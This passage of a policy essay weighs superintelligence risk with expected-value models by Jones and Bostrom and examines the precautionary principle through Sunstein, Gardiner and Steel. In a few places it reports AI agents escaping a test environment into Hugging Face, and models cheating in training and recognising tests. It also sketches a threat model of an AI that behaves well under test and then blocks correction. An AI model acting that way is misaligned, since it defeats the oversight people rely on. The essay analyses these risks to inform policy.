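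Compensation can make up for some harms, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay or receive it, so people exposed to that kind of risk need a say beforehand. The same concern for individuals applies to restrictions, since a delay may deprive some patients of a treatment that would have saved them.

### Losses that have no common measure with gains

Nobody knows how many cured patients would make up for a lasting loss of self-government. Numerical models of such trade-offs need an assumed exchange rate between the two, and critics can fairly say that this assumption determines the result.

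People can often avoid the problem by comparing two specific options. The Israeli judges compared a blanket ban with individual checks and considered how much security and how much harm the ban added, rather than weighing all of security against all of human dignity. A regulator could ask how much sooner new treatments would arrive, and how much control people would lose, if the model led the research instead of assisting with it. If the treatments would arrive three weeks sooner and people would lose most of their control, the regulator could refuse without deciding in general how much control a medical advance is worth.

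This method fails when both differences are large, and the Israeli judges split evenly on the balance even with the narrower comparison. A legislature should then make the choice, because the choice depends more on values than on expertise, and voters can replace legislators.

### Estimates from the party that profits

A developer knows more than anyone else about its models and gains the most from a favourable estimate. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives. But Anthropic's August report on its own pace shows that estimates can mislead without deliberate deceit.

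Drug regulators also depend on companies' own studies, so they require full reports and count missing information against the applicant. AI regulators could do both. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend assessments by outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer, and legal protection for researchers, whom companies can now ban from their services for testing models without permission.

Companies also supply many of the estimates of what regulation would cost. A developer that says a three-month delay would ruin it should have to show its accounts to an independent examiner, just as it should have to show its test results when it says a model is safe.

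### Control as a weight or as a limit

If human control is one good among others, a large enough benefit can justify giving it up. One danger is that people give it up gradually. A company might hand its decisions to AI in ten equal steps, each in return for a real gain. Every step might pass the proportionality test, even though the company would never have traded all its control for the ten gains together.

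Even someone who weighs everything should give control much more weight than an ordinary benefit, because people need it to correct bad forecasts.

The alternative is to treat human control as a limit that no benefit can justify crossing. UNESCO comes close to this view, allowing people to "cede control in limited contexts" but holding that AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Barak also writes of "a line which cannot be crossed", but he means that lawmakers may not restrict a right disproportionately, so a court still has to weigh benefits and harms to find it. A strict limit is more like the ban on torture, which international law does not let governments suspend even in an emergency.

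Such a limit is difficult to define, because every autopilot takes over some control and almost any advanced AI research carries a tiny chance of a permanent loss of control. A workable limit would forbid only steps that carry more than a stated probability of a loss that people cannot reverse, and choosing that probability requires some weighing of risks against benefits. The limit could also do harm, because it would forbid a permanent handover of control even if nothing else could prevent a famine.

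If human control is one factor to weigh against benefits, the developer's directors may argue that faster medical research makes up for having staff approve work they cannot follow. If control is a limit, the directors must show that people can understand, stop and reverse the research before its medical benefits count. In both cases, a government that intervenes should choose the least restrictive measure that protects control.

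The self-government argument supports a limit on losses of human control, while the insurance argument supports weighing those losses very heavily. Supporters of both can agree to weigh reversible losses and forbid irreversible ones. They should compare each step with the control people had at the start, because comparing it only with the previous step would let the company give up all control in small steps.

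## Weighing the benefits of superintelligence against a catastrophe

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out how large a risk of catastrophe the benefits of superintelligence could justify. They rely on models because nobody can test superintelligence on a few volunteers first, as drug companies do with medicines. It does not exist yet and might harm everyone at once. Their estimates of the acceptable risk range from less than 1 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on what they assume about wealth, long life and future generations.

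### The expected-value rule

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under the expected-value rule, people make the choice for which this sum is highest. A simple version for superintelligence needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that building it causes a catastrophe, taken here to be human extinction.
- B is the value of the future if it succeeds.
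- L is the value of the future after a catastrophe.
- S is the value of the future if nobody builds it.

Suppose p is the probability of catastrophe, and B, L and S are the values of success, catastrophe and a future without superintelligence. Building superintelligence is the better choice when (1 − p) × B + p × L is greater than S. If extinction counts as zero, L drops out and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − S/B. For example, if success is worth 100 and the future without superintelligence is worth 80, people should accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If that future is worth 98, they should accept only 2 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much better success would be than a future without superintelligence, which might include many of the same cures, and not just on how good success would be.

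People who treat human control as a limit can still use the rule, but only to choose among options that stay within the limit.

### A year's delay, counted in lives

The simplest calculation counts only how many people alive today would survive. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or immediately end all deaths from disease, ageing and accidents. If it is delayed, some people will die waiting for it. About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.3 billion.

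A year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Suppose the risk is 10 percent now and a year of safety work would cut it to 9 percent. Launching now saves an expected 90 percent of people. With a year's delay, 0.75 percent of people die before the launch and an expected 91 percent of the rest are saved, which is 90.3 percent of the total, or about 26 million more people. If the year cut the risk only to 9.5 percent, waiting would save about 15 million fewer people than launching now.

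The exact threshold is lower than 0.75 points, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It is 0.68 points when the risk starts at 10 percent and 0.38 points when it starts at 50 percent. The death rate is also approximate, because some of the 62 million are babies born during the year and the rate among people now alive will rise as they age. At least 7 percent of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Counted this way, a 5 percent risk could never justify a delay that long, even if the delay removed the whole risk.

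The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence prevented only a fifth of deaths, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold would be the same if superintelligence could prevent every death but ordinary medicine and weaker AI were going to prevent four-fifths of them anyway. But superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the threshold would rise to about 0.85 points.

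Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further. Suppose that, if humanity survives, ten times as many people as are now alive will live later. A year's delay takes almost nothing from them, but extinction means none of them ever live. The threshold then falls to about 0.07 points, and with a thousand times as many future people it is close to zero. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, by this way of counting, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

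Other dangers still limit the delay, because they also threaten future generations. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when further safety work reduces the risk no faster than other dangers add to it. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Some philosophers deny that never being born harms anyone, and for them the threshold stays near 0.75 points.

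Counting years of life instead of lives changes the threshold much only if superintelligence extends life modestly. Suppose it gave everyone ten more years, and people now have an average of 40 years left. Someone who dies during the delay loses ten years, while the average person would lose 50 to extinction. The threshold then falls to 0.15 points. If superintelligence gave everyone a thousand years or more, someone who died during the delay would lose about as many years as someone who died in the catastrophe, and the threshold would return to 0.75.

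### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, they choose how long to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, it raises consumption per person by a rate g and has a probability δ of ending humanity. They should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

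where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is roughly 6.

Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. Another year of AI gives each person an extra 10 percent of a year's consumption. It also carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times a year's consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent, so the AI should run. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than their consumption, and they should stop the AI once that value reaches ten times a year's consumption. If δ is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and they should never switch the AI on.

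How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should stop after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

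Wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is 2. On Jones's numbers, life today is worth 6 units and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. Gaining one more unit would not justify a large risk of losing the 6 that people already have.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch. It compares the discounted wellbeing of everyone, including people not yet born, with and without AI. The highest acceptable risk is again 1 − S/B. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half.

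| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only a little, but longer life raises it a lot. A person's hundredth car is worth far less than the first, while an extra year of healthy life can be worth as much as any other year. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both concern the chance of being alive, so people can trade one directly for the other.

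A rough calculation gives almost the same result. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 percent, so a steady stream of wellbeing is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. Since 50 is about three-quarters of 67, longer life alone would justify a risk of about 25 percent.

The results become stranger when people discount the future less. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If the death rate also halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, so someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing should accept up to a 50 percent chance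 of extinction. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt that we should value humanity's survival by adding up wellbeing.

Jones does not claim to know whether people should stop building AI, and says his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden's extension of the model, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), includes pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected version recommended a pause in some cases, which is a small reason for caution about such models.

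### Bostrom on the best time to launch

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom, who became known for warning about superintelligence, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and could have about 1,400 with it if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people a longer expected life for any risk of extinction p below 97 percent, because (1 − p) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

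The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom also considers launching later, after more safety work. He assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. The model favours an early launch if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because people soon finish the work. If safety never improved, the best choice in the model would be to launch at once, even with a 95 percent risk of extinction.

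Bostrom reports that if people care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3 percent a year, the delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If the starting risk is also 50 percent and there is no safety progress, they should never launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch sooner.

Bostrom's constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He sets it at one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. The real rate is now about 0.75 percent and will rise as people age. In the case with a 20 percent risk, the first year of safety work lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's rate, deaths during that year offset about 2 points, so a long delay is not worthwhile, but at the real rate they offset only 0.6 points. Using 0.75 percent in Bostrom's formula raises the best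 delay from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer is somewhat shorter because the death rate would rise during the wait. This correction doesn't affect the 97 percent result, which depends only on average lifespans.

A more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, at 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they should often hurry to build it and then pause before using it widely, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, with AGI five years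 away and a 20 percent risk, the best choice in the model is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

The case for hurrying depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. It would fail if AGI were dangerous in the laboratory, before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so pausing deployment doesn't by itself keep a system contained.

Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. Work may move to secret or military projects, or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause may turn into a permanent ban. He says his results do not, by themselves, support any particular policy.

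### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes the omission easy to miss, because a patient chooses an operation only for herself.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He thinks most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He himself cares about future generations, which the model leaves out. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only the interests of existing people and has left the other perspective for later work. Haggstrom regards this as a way to avoid responsibility for how policymakers might use the paper.

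A critic commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, since its members were going to die too. The critic also pointed out that existing people care about humanity's future, so a model of their interests should include it. Bostrom answered that he thinks the narrow view deserves study as one part of a more complicated view, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. He also thinks governments in practice spend far more on the living than on future generations.

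Bostrom is right that the interests of people now alive deserve a careful calculation, because without one, supporters of a long delay can overlook the millions who would die during it. But a calculation that leaves out most of what people care about cannot show that they would be wise to accept a 90 percent risk of catastrophe.

### The value of waiting

A delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, provided that people learn something before taking an irreversible step. Suppose a working superintelligence is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future without superintelligence is worth 60. Suppose also that the planned system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Building it now has an expected value of 70, compared with 60 for never building it, so people should build it if those are the only options.

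Now suppose they can wait a year and learn in that time whether the system is safe, but waiting lowers the value of either outcome by 2. If the system is safe, they build it and get 98. If it isn't, they don't build it and get 58. The expected value of waiting is 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 58, which is 86. That is 16 more than building now, although the system is no safer.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning something that could change the decision. If people learned nothing during the year and built the system anyway, waiting would be worth 68.6, slightly less than building now. Even an imperfect test that catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones would make waiting worth about 80.

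Human control affects the calculation too. If people could launch the system, find out within the year that it was dangerous, and switch it off while losing no more than the same 2, launching now would be worth about 87. They would learn as much as they would by waiting and enjoy the benefits sooner. A reliable way to stop and reverse AI development can therefore make delay unnecessary, and it greatly reduces the harm from a mistake.

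Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die in the meantime, and a delay may never end. In this example, waiting is still the better choice unless it has more than a 57 percent chance of leading to a permanent ban on a safe system. The calculation fails if a rival launches the same untested system during the year, because then nobody can use what they have learned.

Jones mentions a 2023 paper by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best when some of its harm is irreversible. Bostrom's paper models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even such weak tests improved the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. They made the average launch later in four scenarios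 and earlier in the other four. Fixing a launch date in advance is therefore a poor plan if people expect to learn more before that date.

### Invented probabilities and hidden averages

All these models need a probability that nobody knows how to measure. In Jones's first model with γ at 1, raising an invented yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent cuts the optimal time to run AI from 40 years to zero. Expert forecasts differ by far more than that. Precise arithmetic can also make a guess look like a finding, especially when a developer chooses the guess.

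Using a range of probabilities is more honest, and Bostrom tries starting risks from 1 to 99 percent. But a table that covers every possibility doesn't show which starting risk is correct. Some decision rules avoid probabilities altogether, though they have their own difficulties.

The 0.75 percent death rate is an average that describes hardly anyone. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a given year, so from a selfish standpoint a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by as little as 0.07 percentage points. A seriously ill person with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would need a cut of almost 10 points. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed.

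Jones also finds that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. In his model, however, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies kept most of the gains, poor people would bear the same risk of extinction for a much smaller benefit. Nobody should use their poverty to justify risking their lives without asking them and guaranteeing them a share of the gains.

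Because it adds up individual risks, Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but in the second case survivors can mourn, rebuild and have children. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two should count differently, and that treating them differently could lower the acceptable risk.

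### A risk that depends on the builders

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has objected that the risk is not fixed but depends on how people build AI. A patient who has chosen a surgeon can do little to change the odds of an operation, but a developer can still spend more of its computing power on safety tests, isolate its models better, or refuse to let them direct research that its staff cannot follow.

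Suppose extra testing would take three months and reduce the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 6 percent. About 0.2 percent of people now alive would die during those three months, so the testing is worth the delay even if we ignore future generations. The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out this option, which may be better than both. Bostrom's timing models let the risk fall, but at rates he sets in advance, as if safety improved just because time passed. In practice, a year in which companies only make their models more capable could increase the risk.

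Amodei's point makes developers more responsible for the risk. A company cannot present a 10 percent risk as necessary for progress if three months' more work could have reduced it to 6 percent. But a company can also use the point as an excuse, by promising to reduce the risk later without giving evidence that it can. Haggstrom complains that Amodei, in an earlier essay, cited his experience of building AI to dismiss theoretical predictions of disaster, without explaining in detail why the predictions were wrong.

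### Conclusions that do not need exact probabilities

People with very different estimates of the danger can still agree on a delay. Suppose they think a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, however large it is. The delay then benefits people now alive, on balance, if the risk is above about 7 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should support it, and so should someone who puts it at 60 percent. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if one of them thought the risk was below about 7 percent, or that the year's work would achieve much less. Concern for future generations lowers the threshold further.

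Jones's results also imply that if γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption does not justify a risk above about 7 percent. A developer that cannot show its risk is smaller than that has to justify the risk mainly by the prospect of longer, healthier lives. It should then explain why these health gains require superintelligence, and why safer, specialised AI could not provide most of them a few years later.

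Even Bostrom's detailed model, which favours speed more than most people would, rarely supports using AGI widely as soon as it exists. It recommends a pause in seven of his eight scenarios when the starting risk is 20 percent, and in all eight when it is 50 percent. A company that hurries towards AGI because of his argument therefore needs to be able to stop when it gets there, even if a rival is only a few months behind.

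## The precautionary principle and its objections

Calculating an acceptable risk requires a probability of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to measure one for superintelligence. The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding without that knowledge. In its most general form, it means that people should not wait for scientific proof before guarding against a serious harm. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) notes that the principle has no universally accepted definition, and that interpretations differ mainly on how much scientific uncertainty should prompt the authorities to act.

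### Three wordings

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as finding a measure too expensive.

The nongovernmental Wingspread Statement came from a three-day meeting in Wisconsin of 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners convened the meeting to define the precautionary principle and discuss how to put it into practice. The participants thought existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt. The statement, reproduced in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever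 an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and whoever wants to carry out the activity has the burden of proof.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the longest of the three and the only one that explains how officials should apply the principle. Officials begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If it gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the size of the risk uncertain, they may choose whether to act.

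| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Effects on health or the environment that exceed the risk society has chosen to accept |
| Evidence required | A threat, without full certainty | A threat, even if some causes remain unproven | A scientific evaluation that finds grounds for concern but cannot settle the risk |
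| Action due | Cost-effective measures, with no delay for lack of proof | Precautionary measures, after examining all the alternatives | Anything from research to a ban, or nothing |
| Who must prove their case | Not stated | Whoever proposes the activity | Depends on the case |

The Rio wording covers only the environment, while the other two also cover health. An AI that might kill people easily falls under those two, but a peaceful and permanent loss of self-government falls under none of the three, so applying the principle to human control extends it.

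The differences matter for the developer who wants a model to do most of the research for its successor. If the Rio wording covered AI, a regulator could not put off acting until it had proof that people would lose control, but it could still decide that stopping the run would cost too much. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to prove its case before starting. A regulator following the Commission would first order an evaluation, and might then make the developer supply the missing evidence.

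### Why the Commission made precaution proportionate

The Commission feared that governments would use precaution to disguise protectionism. A country could keep out foreign beef by citing an undemonstrated danger that exporters could never disprove. The Commission also wanted to correct the belief that precaution means eliminating all risk. Almost any product might carry some unknown danger, so officials who aimed at zero risk could ban almost anything.

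It therefore holds precautionary measures to the same standards as other measures against risk. They must be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review their decision as the science improves.

Proportionality here means matching a measure to the level of risk that society has decided to accept, a decision the Commission calls "eminently political". Officials should also consider milder measures that would achieve the same level of protection. A total ban may be excessive in one case and the only possible response in another. The EU banned exports of British beef during the outbreak of mad cow disease, and in 1998 its Court of Justice held that the authorities need not wait to act until the danger to people was fully apparent.

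Two other parts of the text suit AI development. When harm appears long after exposure, people can reduce it only at the time of exposure, so officials should count effects that may not appear for decades. A fault that an AI system passes on to its successors could be a harm of this kind. Precautionary measures also last until people know enough, rather than until a fixed date. A six-month pause that ended before anyone had learned anything would not meet this standard. The Commission expects research to continue in the meantime and does not accept a tight budget as an excuse for excessive delay.

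### An argument for restricting superintelligence

The precautionary case against building superintelligence has four premises:

- Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.
- This possibility is plausible enough to count.
- People have a remedy that is not itself catastrophic.
- People who face such a threat and have such a remedy should use it without waiting for proof.

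Under the precautionary principle, governments should restrict the development of superintelligence until someone shows that people can control it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, takes a similar position in a debate with Dean Ball, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *Superintelligence*. His institute wants a moratorium until there is broad scientific consensus and public support.

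The claim that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe is easy to defend because it is only about what is possible. Nobody can reverse extinction or correct a system that can prevent correction. Sceptics can point out that people have recovered from every known failure, including the attack on Hugging Face, but those failures involved systems that people could still switch off. If AI improves slowly, people may have many chances to correct their mistakes, which would make a catastrophe less likely but still possible.

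People disagree more about whether the possibility is plausible enough. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, agrees that the feared harm is serious but questions whether there is enough scientific knowledge to invoke the principle, because experts disagree so strongly. The Commission's rules allow officials to invoke it despite such disagreement, since otherwise nobody could use the principle in the cases it was made for. Officials should consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible, and they do not need to estimate the probability of harm.

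Expert worry should still be backed by a believable account of how the harm could happen. An AI system might acquire wrong aims in training, behave well whenever it recognises a test, and then gain enough access to stop people from correcting it. Researchers have seen models cheat in training and recognise tests, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Nobody has seen one system go through the whole sequence, and Uuk and colleagues rated most of the relevant properties only weakly plausible. The danger is therefore credible but unproven, which should be enough for this premise.

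Whether the premise about a remedy holds depends on which remedy is meant. If the main powers agreed to stop and let inspectors into one another's data centres, people would keep today's medicine and today's AI, and would lose only what superintelligence would have added. If one country tried to enforce a ban by bombing another's data centres, it could start a war. If one country stopped alone, the danger might just move elsewhere. The argument works only for an agreement of the first kind, and someone has to show that such an agreement is achievable.

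The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which support only restricting development now. The words "until someone shows" put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread Statement does. If no evidence could satisfy the regulator, a temporary restriction would become a permanent ban, and the losses from it would keep growing. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify in advance what evidence would be enough, and developers would have to gather it from weaker, well-isolated models.

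### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". A strong principle, as he defines it, demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. But regulation creates risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The principle then forbids both nuclear power and coal, and it may well forbid going without electricity too.

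Superintelligence raises the same difficulty, because a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both building it and restricting it. Building it might kill everyone, but restricting it might lead to the deaths of patients whom its discoveries would have saved, and might let a less careful rival build it first.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because of how they perceive risk. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect the side effects of regulation. Newspapers report the death of a patient killed by an AI system, but not the death of one whom a forbidden system might have cured. Other biases favour the builders. Ethics Unwrapped observes that immediate profits influence people more than distant and hypothetical harms. An unprecedented catastrophe also does not come easily to mind. Because biases work in both directions,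 evidence about them cannot settle whether the danger is real.

Missed cures are the weaker of the two AI examples. The deaths matter as much as any others and could run into the millions, but humanity would survive a delay and could still develop the cures later, whereas it could not recover from extinction. Someone who cares especially about irreversible harm to humanity therefore has a reason to treat the two risks differently.

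The objection that stopping would let a rival take the lead is harder to answer, because stopping and continuing both risk the same catastrophe. Suppose whoever builds superintelligence first decides the outcome, and the risk of extinction is 10 percent if a careful developer builds it and 20 percent if its rival does. If the careful developer stops and the rival then has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, the total risk falls to 8 percent. If the rival has a 60 percent chance, the total risk rises to 12 percent. A developer can want to be cautious and still not know which case it is in. An agreement that also stopped the rival would remove the dilemma.

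Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle. He praises most of the Commission's text but objects to its rule that health takes precedence over economic considerations, since a tiny gain in health would not justify an enormous expense. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulation. This is a good rule when regulators can act faster than evidence accumulates, but if AI systems were improving themselves quickly, the strongest evidence might arrive too late for regulators to act on it.

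### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases that meet certain conditions. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) sets out Gardiner's argument using a choice between two options. With the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option seems wiser because its worst outcome is much milder. The rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is called maximin.

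Used everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner took three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
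- The threat is credible.

Superintelligence comes close to meeting the condition on probabilities. Experts' risk estimates vary enormously, and even one expert's estimate can change sharply, as David Dalrymple's did. But a rough range can be enough to make a decision. If everyone agreed that the risk was between 10 and 50 percent, and that the benefits justified at most 7 percent, they could reject the project without knowing the exact figure. They could not do so if the range were 1 to 50 percent, because the risk might then be below 7 percent. Sunstein calls this method breakeven analysis.

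The condition that people care little about further gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who already lives comfortably may not care much about becoming ten times richer, but most people would care about a cure for cancer, and a dying patient might care about nothing else. Sunstein argues more generally that maximin works badly when it would eliminate large benefits or potential "miracles". The condition becomes more plausible if the restriction is temporary and lets specialised AI continue medical research, because people then give up much less.

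People can hardly accept extinction, but maximin compares the worst outcomes of all the options. If a country stops alone and a rival may still build an uncontrollable system, the worst outcome of stopping is also extinction, so maximin gives no reason to stop. The threat is credible enough, for the reasons already given, but Gardiner's rule supports a restriction only if the restriction also binds rivals and does not itself cause a catastrophe.

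*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture what precaution involves, and points instead to a set of practices drawn from navigation. By contrast, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on a willingness to give bad outcomes extra weight, even when people know the probabilities.

A gamble with a 90 percent chance of 100 and a 10 percent chance of nothing has an expected value of 90. Someone who counts the bad outcome as if it were twice as likely values the gamble at 80, so they would prefer a certain 85 to the gamble but take the gamble over a certain 75. Giving bad outcomes extra weight in this way suits decisions about superintelligence better than maximin does, because people can be very cautious about extinction and still give some weight to cures. They still have to decide how much extra weight extinction deserves.

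### Steel's requirement of consistency

In response to the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, the philosopher Daniel Steel (2014) argues that anyone who invokes it should state how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and which precaution they recommend. He then applies two tests. A precaution passes the consistency test if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.

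One version of the principle might be that governments should restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. The paralysis Sunstein describes arises because the strong principle he criticizes counts almost any harm supported by almost any evidence. This version sets a higher standard for both harm and evidence, so it rules out some options and allows others.

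The results depend on what counts as a catastrophe. If only events from which humanity could never recover count, missed cures do not qualify, and a joint restriction on superintelligence passes the consistency test as long as enforcing it is unlikely to start a world war. If millions of deaths are enough, missed cures may qualify too, and the same version of the principle would forbid both building superintelligence and delaying it. Under either definition, a restriction by one country alone fails if it could plausibly help a reckless rival.

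Critics can fairly complain that people might choose the definition that gives them the answer they want. The best safeguard is to fix the definition before considering any policy and then apply it to every option. A government that counts speculative harms from AI must also count equally speculative harms from restricting AI. Steel's approach shows where people disagree about values, though it does not remove the disagreement.

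### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Precaution also runs into difficulty when the feared harm is almost unlimited. If humanity's survival would allow ten quadrillion people to live in the future, a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction is an expected loss of a million lives. A stranger could then demand your savings by claiming, without evidence, that refusing would doom humanity. You cannot be completely certain that he is lying, so if you multiply probabilities by lives, you might conclude that you should pay.

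The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, it is also enough to reject one, since the precaution might lead to catastrophe too. For example, a pause in AI research could conceivably prevent a discovery that would have stopped a deadly asteroid. When every action has a remote chance of ending the world and a remote chance of saving it, those chances are no help in choosing between actions.

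One solution is to ignore probabilities at or below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. But people can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall within the limit. A thousand training runs that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of about one in a thousand. Regulators who set such a limit should therefore apply it to a whole programme of AI development.

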